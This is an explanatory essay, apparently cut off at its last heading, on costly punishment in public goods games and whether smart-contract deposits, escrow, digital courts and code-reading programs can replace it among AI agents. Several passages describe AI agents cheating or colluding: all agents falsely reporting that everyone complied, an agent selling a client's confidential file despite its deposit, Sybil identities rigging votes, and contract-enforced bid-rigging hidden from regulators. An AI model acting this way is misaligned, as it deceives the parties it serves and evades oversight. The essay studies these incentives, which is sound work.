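# Does programmable enforcement solve the problem of costly punishment among AI agents?

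## The punishment puzzle and enforcement by code

Costly punishment means giving up money or effort, or taking a risk, to make a cheat worse off. Biologists and economists have studied it for decades because cooperation in groups tends to last while somebody punishes cheats and to decay when nobody does, and because the punisher bears a burden that the rest of the group escapes. With programmable enforcement, a program that holds money can fine a cheat, or refuse to pay one, under rules that everyone accepted beforehand, so nobody has to take on that burden at the time. Developers are now building it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks, buy services and strike deals for the people and firms that run them. Researchers disagree about whether it removes the old problem or only moves it elsewhere, and a small worked game makes the disagreement easier to follow.

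### Five agents and a common pot

Five agents start a round with 10 coins each. Each agent can put all 10 into a common pot or keep them. The organiser triples whatever is in the pot and splits it equally among all five, including any that put in nothing. Economists call this a public goods game, and much of the laboratory work on punishment uses some version of it.

If all five pay in, the pot grows from 50 to 150 and each agent leaves with 30. If nobody pays in, each leaves with the 10 it came with. But take one agent's choice by itself. Its 10 coins become 30, and a fifth of that, 6 coins, comes back to it. The other 24 go to its neighbours. Paying in therefore costs an agent 4 coins whatever the others do. A free rider among four contributors collects 24 from the pot, still has its own 10, and leaves with 34, while the contributors drop to 24 each. Each agent gains by not cooperating,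 though all do better if all cooperate, and that is what makes the game a social dilemma. (With n agents and a multiplier r, a coin returns r/n to the agent that gave it, so the dilemma exists whenever r lies between 1 and n. Here r is 3 and n is 5.)

Now let agents punish. After seeing who paid in, an agent may spend coins to destroy three times as many of somebody else's. Experimenters often use that ratio: in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, for instance, each deduction point cost the player who assigned it 1 point and the target 3. With one free rider in the group, the round can end like this:

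| | Nobody punishes | One contributor spends 2 | All four contributors spend 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 34 | 28 | 22 |
| Contributor that punishes | – | 22 | 23 |
| Contributor that does not punish | 24 | 24 | – |
| Whole group | 130 | 122 | 114 |

A single punisher is enough to deter an agent that plans ahead, since free riding leaves it with 28 coins instead of the 30 it would have had by contributing. But the free rider is still the richest agent in the group, which matters if agents copy whoever is doing best. To push it below every contributor, a lone punisher would have to spend 6 coins and end with 18, while the other contributors kept 24. If all four contributors punish, each needs to spend only 1 coin.

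The bottom row shows that punishment destroys value. Every coin spent on it destroys three more, so the group is poorer in that round and recovers the loss only if cheats behave sufficiently better afterwards, which sometimes doesn't happen. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. Allowing punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on the set-up.

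### Why punishers lose ground

In the middle column of the table, the agent that punished has 22 coins, while the contributors that didn't punish have 24. Economists call those contributors second-order free riders because they cooperate but leave the cost of punishing cheats to others.

Repeated play reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose that spending 2 coins on punishment gets the free rider to contribute in the next round. Each contributor then earns 30 coins instead of 24, so the punisher gains 6 for the 2 it spent, a net gain of 4. The contributors that didn't punish also gain 6 but spend nothing, so each agent does better still by leaving the punishment to another.

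Punishers earn the same 30 as other contributors when there are no cheats, and less than them when there are. A strategy that never earns more than its rival and sometimes earns less will become less common under any process that favours high earners, whether natural selection, imitation, or a firm replacing its less profitable software agents. Once punishers are scarce, cheating becomes profitable again. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) presents this as an evolutionary puzzle, because people in experiments do pay to punish strangers, even in anonymous, one-off encounters.

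Punishing the non-punishers as well, an obvious repair, recreates the problem because it also lowers the punisher's payoff, which gives agents a reason to leave it to others. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, describe an endless regress in which solving the second-order problem requires solving a third-order one, and so on.

The severity of this problem depends on how much it costs to punish. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) reports an experiment that ran a contribution game through successive "generations" of players and varied the cost of punishing. At 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents, they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations. At 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. So anything that makes punishment cheaper is useful, even if it doesn't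 make it free.

The evidence suggests that punishment does need to impose a loss on the cheat. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had 224 students play 40 rounds in groups of four. When players could pay to cut each other's earnings, contributions climbed steadily. When they could only send each other ratings of disapproval, contributions rose for a few rounds and then fell to roughly the level of groups that had no way to respond. The result doesn't show that the punisher must also bear a loss, and programmable enforcement tries to penalise cheats without one.

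### Peer punishment and pool punishment

The punishment discussed so far is peer punishment, in which individual members pay to impose a loss on a cheat they have observed. The older institutional answer is pool punishment, in which members pay in advance into a fund that hires an enforcer, much as taxpayers fund a police force.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, point out that the cost of peer punishment rises with the number of cheats and is zero when there are none, while the cost of pool punishment is the same however many there are. In the five-agent game, each agent would pay 1 coin into the fund before anyone knows who will cheat. At the usual ratio, those 5 coins pay for 15 coins of fines, enough to fine three cheats 5 each, which is more than the 4 each gained by cheating. If the threat works and everybody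 contributes, each agent ends the round with 29 coins, compared with 30 if everybody had contributed under peer punishment.

An agent that pays into the pot but skips the 1-coin levy also ends on 30. The fund still has 4 coins and the threat of punishment remains, so the agent that skipped the levy is better off than the four that paid it. The second-order free-rider problem therefore returns as non-payment of the levy. In the mathematical model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011), the fund outlasts peer punishment only if the enforcer also fines members who fail to support it. Experiments with human players broadly support this result.

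### A market of strangers

Human groups get around these problems with the help of things such as reputation, long acquaintance, and the possibility of going to court. AI agents may have much less to rely on. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, expect a layer of the economy to emerge in which agents trade with one another too fast, and in too many places at once, for people to supervise each transaction. They cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", a sudden collapse that automated traders are thought to have set off, as a warning of what can happen when machines interact at such speed.

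Tomašev and colleagues propose software that enforces the outcomes of deals, and a power for regulators to revoke a misbehaving agent's credentials and shut it out of the network. They also propose three tiers of oversight. Automated overseers would apply basic rules and flag anomalies, automated adjudicators would place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gather evidence, and human experts would handle the hardest cases. Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that AI agents may be easier than people to coordinate through such formal mechanisms. They have not tested these proposals and call for pilot programmes.

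They also discuss Sybil attacks, in which one operator creates many fake identities, as a weakness that directly affects peer punishment. An agent that can return under a new name has little to fear from bad reviews or punishment by its neighbours. Money it deposited before the deal began is harder to abandon.

Part of the infrastructure for such a market already exists, including x402, a protocol that lets one program pay another over the web. Base's *Pay for services with x402* explains that an agent requests data, the server replies with the code "402 Payment Required" and a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment attached. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that the protocol's governing body was operating with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support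 for x402 transactions* reports that sites on Cloudflare's network send more than a billion 402 replies a day, though these are demands for payment, not completed sales.

A payment protocol does not guarantee that the buyer gets what it paid for. Two draft standards for Ethereum, the blockchain on which many such programs run, address this problem. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes public registries where agents can look up each other's identity, past ratings and independent checks of their work. *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust* (Matos) reported the announcement that ERC-8004 was heading for Ethereum's main network. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) specifies how one agent can hire another with the money locked up until the job is done.

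### One deal, from deposit to payout

Say a travel company's agent wants 200 hotel descriptions translated into Portuguese by Friday and finds a translation agent that will do it for 100 dollars. They have never dealt with each other before. The client could pay first and never get the translations, or the translator could deliver first and never get paid.

The two agents use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them when stated conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so neither agent can secretly alter the program or the balance. Under ERC-8183, the client opens a job in the contract and enters the description, the deadline, the translator's address and the address of an evaluator, the party that will judge the work. The two agents agree on a price, and the client sends 100 dollars in digital tokens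 to the contract. The contract holds the money in escrow until the terms of the deal are met, and the client can no longer take it back on its own.

The translator does the work and submits a short digital fingerprint of the finished file. From then on the evaluator decides. If it approves, the contract pays the translator, less any fees. If it rejects, the contract refunds the client. If it does nothing, anyone may trigger a refund after the deadline, which leaves the translator unpaid.

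So far only the client has money at risk. The core standard doesn't require the translator to put down a deposit, which is money an agent locks up beforehand and loses if it breaks the rules. A developer's post in the discussion thread for *ERC-8183* describes an extension, running on a test network, that adds deposits for agents and a panel of three reviewers who settle disputes by majority vote. Suppose the translator has locked up 40 dollars through an extension like this. If it misses Friday's deadline, the contract can verify this from its own records and confiscate the deposit. Automatic confiscation of a deposit after a provable offence is called slashing. In the five-agent game, a deposit of 5 coins would have been enough to deter free riding. A free rider that lost its deposit would end with 29 coins, compared with 30 if it had contributed and got its deposit back.

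Slashing began as a way to discipline the computers underneath. Ethereum relies on validators, operators that vote on which transactions the blockchain accepts and that back their votes with deposits. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger loses part of its deposit. Any other computer can compare the two signatures, so nobody needs to exercise judgement. (Older systems such as Bitcoin use miners, who compete with computing power instead of deposits.)

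A clumsy translation leaves no such evidence. The contract can check signatures, balances and the time, but not whether the Portuguese is any good. For that it needs an oracle, a service that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract. In this deal the oracle is the evaluator. ERC-8183 lets the client act as its own evaluator, but a dishonest client could then read the translation, reject it and take the refund. The evaluator can also be another program, if a program can check the job, or a third party, whom both sides must trust because its verdict is final under the core standard. Crapis and colleagues advise using reputation or deposits when the stakes are high. ERC-8004, by De Rossi and colleagues, provides for outside agents that put up deposits and re-run a job to check it, but leaves the rewards and penalties for those agents to other protocols. CryptoSlate, a trade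 publication, judged in 2026 that none of the candidate methods for backing an evaluator's verdict had become a settled standard.

### What "the cost of punishing" covers

In the five-agent game, punishing cost 1 coin for every 3 destroyed, but in the translation deal the cost has four parts.

Somebody first has to detect the offence. In the laboratory this usually takes no effort, because the screen shows every player what the others contributed. In the deal, someone has to read all or a sample of the 200 hotel descriptions, which takes time or computing power even if the translator is honest. Checking looks like wasted money when nobody cheats, but stopping the checks would make cheating profitable.

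Then someone has to decide whether what they found counts as an offence and how to respond. This is easy when an agent misses a deadline, and hard when it delivers an accurate but stiff translation and its instructions never mentioned style. Writing the rules in advance only means doing this work earlier.

Code has its clearest advantage in carrying out the penalty, the part of punishment that experiments charge for most directly. The contract moves the money, so no neighbour has to give up coins to make it happen. Some small costs remain. A smart contract cannot start on its own, so some party has to send a transaction to trigger it and pay the network's fee. ERC-8183 recommends letting anyone trigger an overdue refund, and a client owed 100 dollars has a strong incentive to do so. Deposits also tie up money that an agent could have used elsewhere.

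The last cost of punishing is retaliation. Sparks and colleagues count injury, revenge and lost relationships among the costs to punishers, though players in their experiment learned only the total punishment they had received, so they could not easily tell whom to retaliate against. Retaliation is a greater concern in experiments that allow several rounds of punishment in a row. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), players first punished those who had not contributed, but in later rounds provocation by other players became one reason to punish. An agent gains nothing by taking revenge on a smart contract, but it can avoid deals that name a strict evaluator. Evaluators have a reason to mind under the sample code for ERC-8183, which pays their fee only when they approve the work.

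## The view that automatic penalties remove the cost of punishing

If a contract takes a cheater's deposit automatically, no member of the group has to decide whether to punish, and none can leave the punishing to others. Matsushima and Noda (2020) argue for this view in *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement* by comparing smart contracts with courts. When a victim is reluctant to pay for a lawsuit, the threat of one isn't credible, so people break agreements that the law would have upheld. A program that can fine the offender at much lower cost makes the threat of punishment credible.

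The five-agent game has the same weakness. Suppose it is the last round and one agent has kept its coins. A neighbour that spends 2 coins on punishment gets nothing back, because there is no later round in which the free rider could behave better. A free rider that thinks ahead expects to go unpunished, so it cheats. With a smart contract, the agents agree on the penalty before anybody has cheated and can't cancel it afterwards. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, describe this as letting a player commit to acting irrationally in certain situations, which makes an otherwise empty threat credible.

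A credible threat also costs little, because agents that believe it don't free ride. If all five agents expect to lose their deposits for free riding, they all contribute, the contract returns every deposit, and each agent ends the round with 30 coins, for a group total of 150. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, and the contract never has to carry out the penalty. When contributors punished a free rider with their own money, the group total was 122 or 114.

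### How large the deposit has to be

An agent that cheats gains g, but with probability p the contract detects the offence and takes the agent's deposit, D. An honest agent gets its deposit back. On average, cheating therefore yields g − pD more than honesty, so it is unprofitable when the deposit exceeds g/p.

In the five-agent game, an agent gains 4 coins by free riding. If the contract catches half of all free riders, the deposit has to be more than 8. With a deposit of 9, a free rider among four contributors ends the round with 34 coins if it escapes and 25 if it is caught. That averages 29.5, less than the 30 it would have had by contributing.

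| Chance of detection | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| Certain | 4 coins |
| 1 in 2 | 8 coins |
| 1 in 10 | 40 coins |
| 1 in 100 | 400 coins |

The gain that matters is the largest one an agent could make in any situation that the agreement covers. Matsushima and Noda set their fine this way, at slightly more than the most that an agent could ever gain by breaking its word. (If the contract sometimes fines honest agents by mistake, p has to be the difference between a cheat's chance of a fine and an honest agent's, and the deposit grows accordingly.)

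### Nobody is a punisher any more

Peer punishment works only while enough agents are willing to punish. Suppose an agent gains 4 coins by free riding, and each punisher in its group spends 1 coin to make it lose 3. It then takes two punishers among the other four group members to cancel the gain. If groups form at random from a large population and a fraction f of agents punish, a free rider expects to lose 12f coins, so free riding pays whenever fewer than a third of agents are punishers. Punishers' share of the population also tends to shrink, because they earn less than other contributors whenever there is someone to punish.

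With deposits, a free rider expects to lose pD whoever its neighbours are, so enforcement no longer depends on how common punishers are. An agent that would have punished and one that would have left it to others both earn 30 coins when everybody contributes, and both earn 24 when one agent cheats. Under peer punishment, their earnings differed by 1 or 2 coins. Selection therefore no longer favours either type, which solves the second-order free-rider problem as biologists usually state it.

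The deposit must be larger, however, if agents copy the richest member of their own group instead of calculating which choice pays them more. A free rider with an expected 29.5 coins could have expected more by contributing, so agents that calculate will contribute. But the free rider is still ahead of the four contributors it cheated, who have 24 each, so agents that copy the richest member will free ride too unless the expected fine is more than 10 coins. At a detection rate of one half, that requires a deposit of more than 20 coins.

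### Contracts that redirect rewards

Losing a deposit punishes one specified offence. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a much more general result about agents that can sign binding agreements to transfer rewards to one another.

The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, shows how such a transfer works. In one version, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves its partner with 0. Each player therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose both sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other player a fine of 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. If both defect, the fines cancel out and each still earns 1, but a player who cooperates with a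 defector now earns 1.5 instead of 0. So each player does best to cooperate, whatever it expects the other to do.

The theorem extends this to games with many steps and any number of players. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if every other agent accepts. Christoffersen and colleagues assume that all agents can observe everything that happens in the game, and that contracts can attach a transfer to any relevant event. Under those conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan would still be its best choice at every later point in the game, which rules out empty threats.) Many results in this field are weaker, showing only that a good equilibrium exists, perhaps alongside several bad ones.

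The proposer has a selfish reason to choose the best joint plan. It can write a contract that makes any departure from that plan unprofitable, then charge the others for the improvement until each is only just willing to sign. Because it keeps whatever is left over, it does best when the total payoff is as large as possible.

That also means the proposer takes all the gains. In the five-agent game, each agent would have 10 coins without a contract, while full cooperation yields 150 in total. The proposer can leave the other four with 10 coins each and keep 110. The theorem allows this because it concerns only the total. In *Fair Contracts* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a separate agent whose objective includes fairness offers the contracts. The paper reports that this agent can learn terms that equalise outcomes without making the group less productive.

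The rule of unanimous acceptance also matters a lot, because an agent that refuses to sign cancels the deal for everyone and goes back to 10 coins. If the other four could sign and contribute without it, it would collect 34 coins by staying out, and agents could again free-ride, this time by refusing to join.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether learning programs would discover such contracts for themselves. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring reward. The games ranged from single-move ones to simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a shared resource. Agents that could sign contracts generally learned to cooperate where agents trained separately, without contracts, did not. The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*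 (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), uses a special training method, though, because agents otherwise have trouble exploring what the contracts can do for them.

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that payment is certain. A simulator can subtract any amount from an agent's reward, and no agent can disappear or be too poor to pay. A blockchain contract, however, can move only the money it already holds.

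Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a simpler agreement, in which agents promise in advance to share a fixed proportion of whatever they earn. The program enforcing it needs to know what each agent earned, but doesn't have to define an offence or work out who cheated. In the five-agent game, paying in costs an agent 4 coins and brings each of the other four 6. If every agent gives away 40% of its earnings, split equally among the others, an agent that pays in breaks even, because its own loss shrinks to 2.4 coins and it gets 2.4 back from what the others gain. Above 40%, it prefers to contribute. But Willis and colleagues find that the necessary share depends heavily on the structure of the game, and that in some games with many players the agents would have to give away almost everything.

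### Threats that work in a single round

Agents that meet repeatedly can discipline each other without fines by threatening to stop cooperating if the others stop. Strangers that meet once have no later round in which to carry out this threat. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) shows how smart contracts can reproduce such threats in a single round.

Each agent submits a rule, called a reaction function, that specifies what it will do for every combination of actions by the others. It also locks up enough money to honour the rule. A coordinating contract then looks for a set of actions consistent with all the rules, makes the payments and returns the unused money. In the prisoner's dilemma, the useful rule is "cooperate if and only if the other player does". If both players submit it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with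 the rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard take mutual cooperation as the outcome because both players prefer it. If one player switches to "always defect", the outcome is mutual defection, and that player earns 1 instead of 2.

For public goods games, they recommend a rule under which each agent pays the average of what the others pay, rounded down to a whole coin. Suppose five agents can each pay any whole number of coins from 0 to 10, and all submit this rule. The highest consistent outcome is that each pays 10 coins and ends with 30. If one agent insists on paying 9, each of the others sees an average of 9.75, rounds it down and also pays 9, so everyone ends with 28. If the others rounded up instead, they would still pay 10, and the agent paying 9 would end with 30.4, more than the 30 it would get by paying 10. If one agent insists on paying nothing, the average keeps falling until all five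 pay nothing.

The rule also reverses the usual disadvantage of punishers. Suppose one agent refuses to pay, another pays its 10 coins unconditionally, and the remaining three match the average. The three matchers settle on 5 coins each. The refuser ends with 25 coins, less than the 30 it would have had by matching, so the rule penalizes refusing. The matchers end with 20 each, and the unconditional contributor, which left the punishing to them, ends with 15, the least in the group.

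Gudmundsson and Hougaard tested whether rules like this could spread among free riders. They simulated a four-player public goods game with a pool of 500 rules, all pure free riding at first, and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with slightly altered copies of the best. They ran the simulation 100 times, for a total of 15 billion games. At the high contribution levels the pool eventually reached, the typical surviving rule was very close to matching the average, rounded down. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) also studies a one-shot mechanism in which players bind themselves to contribute according to what others contribute.

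Reaction functions have two drawbacks. First, with four or more players, they can support any outcome as an equilibrium, however bad, so Gudmundsson and Hougaard have to add conditions about which rules sensible players would choose. Second, carrying out the threat hurts everyone. When one of five agents refuses to pay and the other four match its refusal, all five end with 10 coins, whereas the four would have had 24 each if they had put up with the free rider. That doesn't matter as long as the threat works. But if the refuser is a badly written program that doesn't respond to incentives, the other four lose 14 coins each, while slashing its deposit would have cost them nothing.

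### A court made up of the parties

These schemes depend on the contract having a record of what each agent did. Often it has none, because the work happens outside the system that runs the contract. Matsushima and Noda's main proposal, the digital court, relies on reports from the agents themselves.

Every agent puts a deposit into the contract and then carries out its side of the agreement off the blockchain. Afterwards, each agent reports which of the others kept their word. The contract fines an agent if a majority of the others reporting on it say it broke the agreement, and ignores the agent's own defence. Agents also put up a small extra sum for each verdict, and in the simplest design they all lose it if their reports disagree. The contract destroys the fines, so no agent earns anything by getting another convicted.

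An agent loses money if its report doesn't match the others', so if it expects them to tell the truth, it does best to tell the truth too. But if all the agents expect each other to acquit a cheat, they all acquit it and keep their money. Matsushima and Noda prove that no smart contract can exclude such outcomes if agents care only about money, because by the time the agents report, the truth has no effect on what they stand to gain or lose. For AI agents, perhaps the most worrying of these outcomes is that they all report that everyone kept their word, because they can do so without checking anything.

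The remedy relies on a few agents that like to tell the truth for its own sake. Reports can now take any value from 0 for innocent to 1 for guilty, and the small fine grows with the distance between one agent's report and another's. Honest agents shift their reports slightly towards the truth. Selfish agents want to be close to the others, so they shift theirs too, and each expects the rest to do the same. This leaves only one equilibrium. Suppose 5% of agents are honest, 1% like to lie, and the rest care only about money. When the fine for disagreement is very small, a selfish agent reports about 0.83 for a guilty defendant, and the court counts anything above 0.5 as a vote to convict. If liars instead outnumber honest agents five to one, selfish agents report about 0.17 and the guilty defendant goes free. The court therefore works if agents believe that honesty is more common than malice,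 even if both are rare.

The design works less well for two parties than for five. In the translation deal from the previous section, only the client's report would count against the translator, so a malicious client could make an honest translator lose its deposit. Matsushima and Noda have further designs that give even malicious agents a reason to report truthfully, but these designs require larger fines when reports disagree.

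The court also enforces agreements that no real court would enforce. Matsushima and Noda describe two bidders at an auction for an item that both value at 100 dollars. They agree to bid nothing, let chance decide who wins, and have the winner pay the loser 50 dollars. Such a ring normally needs a long relationship, because the winner would otherwise keep the money. With deposits of slightly over 50 dollars, two strangers can do it even if they never meet again. A regulator who reads the contract on the blockchain can tell that they agreed on something, but not what.

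### What deposits cost

Deposits tie up money even when nobody cheats. Mamageishvili and Schlegel (2019), in *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification*, point out that economists designing rules on paper can threaten enormous fines at no cost, since nobody ever has to pay them. On a blockchain, the contract must hold the money for the fine from the start, because an agent can walk away at any time. Even if the contract never imposes the fine, the agents lose the use of that money, and may have to borrow it or hold it in a currency whose value swings.

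Mamageishvili and Schlegel model a seller who has to send a file to a buyer. The contract can't detect whether the file was sent, but with some probability it requires proof, which costs the seller something to produce. They show that the two parties together must lock up at least the seller's gain from not sending the file divided by the probability of a check, plus the cost of the proof. This is the deposit condition again, with an extra term to reimburse an honest seller. The buyer can supply the whole sum, which then works as a price that the seller collects after proving delivery.

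The two parties can then choose between locking up more money and checking more often. Suppose the seller would save 100 dollars by not sending the file, a proof costs 25 dollars, and tying up money costs 1% over the life of the deal. The cheapest arrangement under Mamageishvili and Schlegel's formula is to check about one deal in five and lock up roughly 520 dollars. The checks then cost about 5 dollars per deal, and so does the idle money. If the deal would make the parties less than about 10 dollars better off between them, it isn't worth making, because enforcement would cost more than they gain. If idle money becomes four times as expensive, the best contract has the parties check about twice as often, which shifts some of the cost from deposits to checks.

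In the five-agent game, the deposit costs little as long as detection is good. At the same 1% per round, a deposit of 8 coins costs an agent 0.08 coins, compared with a levy of 1 coin under pool punishment. When the contract detects only one cheat in a hundred, the deposit rises to 400 coins and costs 4 per round. Cooperation raises each agent's payoff from 10 coins to 30, and at a detection rate of about 1 in 500 the cost of the deposit cancels that gain.

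Supporters of the optimistic view can fairly reply that, unlike the cost of punishing, the cost of a deposit can't be passed on to other agents, because each agent must post its own to take part. The group still pays something for enforcement, but it no longer depends on volunteers to do so.

### Agents with nothing more to lose

Matsushima and Noda observe that a smart contract, unlike a court, cannot make anyone pay a fine they didn't agree to beforehand. An agent that cheats can therefore lose no more than its deposit. If it would gain more than that by cheating, it may choose to cheat and lose the deposit.

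Deals between AI agents could easily go wrong in this way. In the translation deal, the translator put down a 40-dollar deposit on a 100-dollar job, which may be enough to make it deliver by Friday. But if the hotel descriptions mention next season's prices, and a rival company would pay 1,000 dollars to see them, the translator can sell the file and still be far ahead even if it is caught and loses its deposit. The same problem arises if it uses one deposit to back ten jobs at once, since it can cheat all ten clients and lose the deposit only once.

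Raising the deposit to cover the worst case keeps out agents that can't afford it, however honest they are. Matsushima and Noda concede that their court may be unavailable to parties that are short of cash. A start-up's agent with 50 dollars cannot make a credible promise about a secret worth 1,000 dollars, while a well-funded agent that intends to cheat can easily pay the deposit.

The limit is harder to get around when new identities are easy to create. An agent that comes back under a new name has no record of past offenses, so the deposit alone has to deter it each time. False identities can also corrupt the digital court. If one operator secretly runs three of the five agents, it has enough votes to convict either of the other two and to protect all three of its own. Penalties beyond the deposit, such as a ban or a lawsuit against the agent's owner, require a lasting identity and usually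 someone willing to go to the trouble of imposing them.

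## The view that agents able to verify each other's code need no punisher

A deposit deters an agent from cheating only if the agent can afford the deposit and would gain less than that amount by cheating. Neither limit applies if agents can read each other's programs before they act, because an agent can then refuse to cooperate with any program that would cheat it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this idea in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

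### The exact-match program

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the game is played once and both players submit the same short program, which researchers call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other player's program is identical to its own code, and otherwise defects.

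If both players submit CliqueBot, the two copies match, so both cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even without a deposit or a second round.

Tennenholtz's general result is much broader. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that exact-match programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual defection, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

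CliqueBot also fails to cooperate when the other program's code differs trivially from its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy that differs only by a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. The original and the copy defect against each other, and both earn 1. Exact matching can work if developers agree on a text beforehand, but agents whose developers independently write the same rule in slightly different words will defect against each other.

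### Running the other program

One repair is to judge the other program by what it does. A program could simulate the other and copy its move, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. An earlier design by Oesterheld avoids this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulate the other.

Suppose that probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations, 19 on average, which ends when a simulated program cooperates without running a simulation of its own. The program that simulated it then cooperates too, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, these programs cooperate only 5% of the time, so the defector earns 1.1 on average instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Differences in the programs'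 comments or wording don't affect these results.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. If each program has a 5% chance of stopping without simulating the others, the chance that the whole process ever finishes is only about 5%. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number that limits how deep its simulations can go. The program also controls the random numbers that the programs it simulates receive, so that they stop sooner than it does. These programs finish with probability 1, but when the stopping probability is small, their average running time is infinite unless they store and reuse results.

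Cooper and colleagues prove that if such programs all have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, including those that require coordination, as long as each player gets more than its guaranteed minimum. If each program has only its own private random numbers, this still holds for payoffs that don't require coordination, in games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do. The five-agent game is such a game because every contribution gives each agent 6 coins. Five simulating programs could therefore sustain full contribution, with 30 coins each.

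Cooperation is harder to sustain in other games. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the other two with nothing. If both of the others hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Without common random numbers, a pirate's program can defect three-quarters of the time, and the other two programs detect this independently, so often only one of them hires a lawyer. The defector averages at least 10.65 pieces however the others respond, so cooperation breaks down. Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs relying only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game, apart from programs that punish by never finishing.

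### Proving what the other program will do

The second repair uses proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, because its proof system proves only true statements.

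When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem resolves this. Under this result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by the theorem it can prove P. Both programs therefore cooperate if they search far enough to find the proof.

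Outcomes between such programs are hard to guess, even when each can read the other completely. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) presents some programs that unexpectedly cooperate with each other and others that unexpectedly defect. CupodBot, for example, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When it meets DupocBot, which sounds no friendlier, DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one exploited.

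### Why refusing is cheaper than punishing

An agent that punishes a free rider in the five-agent game gives up coins that its neighbours keep. Against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, however, a program that refuses to cooperate earns 1, while a program that cooperates with everybody earns 0. The unconditional cooperator is the second-order free rider here, since it leaves others to deter defectors, but it earns less than the program that refuses.

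The threat to defect against a defector is also credible, even in a single round, because carrying it out, unlike peer punishment, immediately benefits the program's owner.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those that earned more became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every population ended in complete cooperation, usually with DupocBot alongside programs that cooperate unconditionally. The two kinds earn the same when there are no defectors. With the study's payoffs, a newly arrived defector would earn more than the rest if more than half the population cooperated unconditionally. But while defectors are present, conditional cooperators such as DupocBot earn more than unconditional ones, so their share of the population rises again.

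Refusing to cooperate costs nothing only if an agent can refuse the cheat alone. An agent that withholds its coins from a common pot can't do this, because it also takes 6 coins from each fellow contributor. The argument therefore applies best to agents that deal in pairs, like the client and the translator in the hotel deal. If the client's agent could read the translator's program and see that it would deliver, they would need neither a deposit nor a punisher.

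### From short programs to language models

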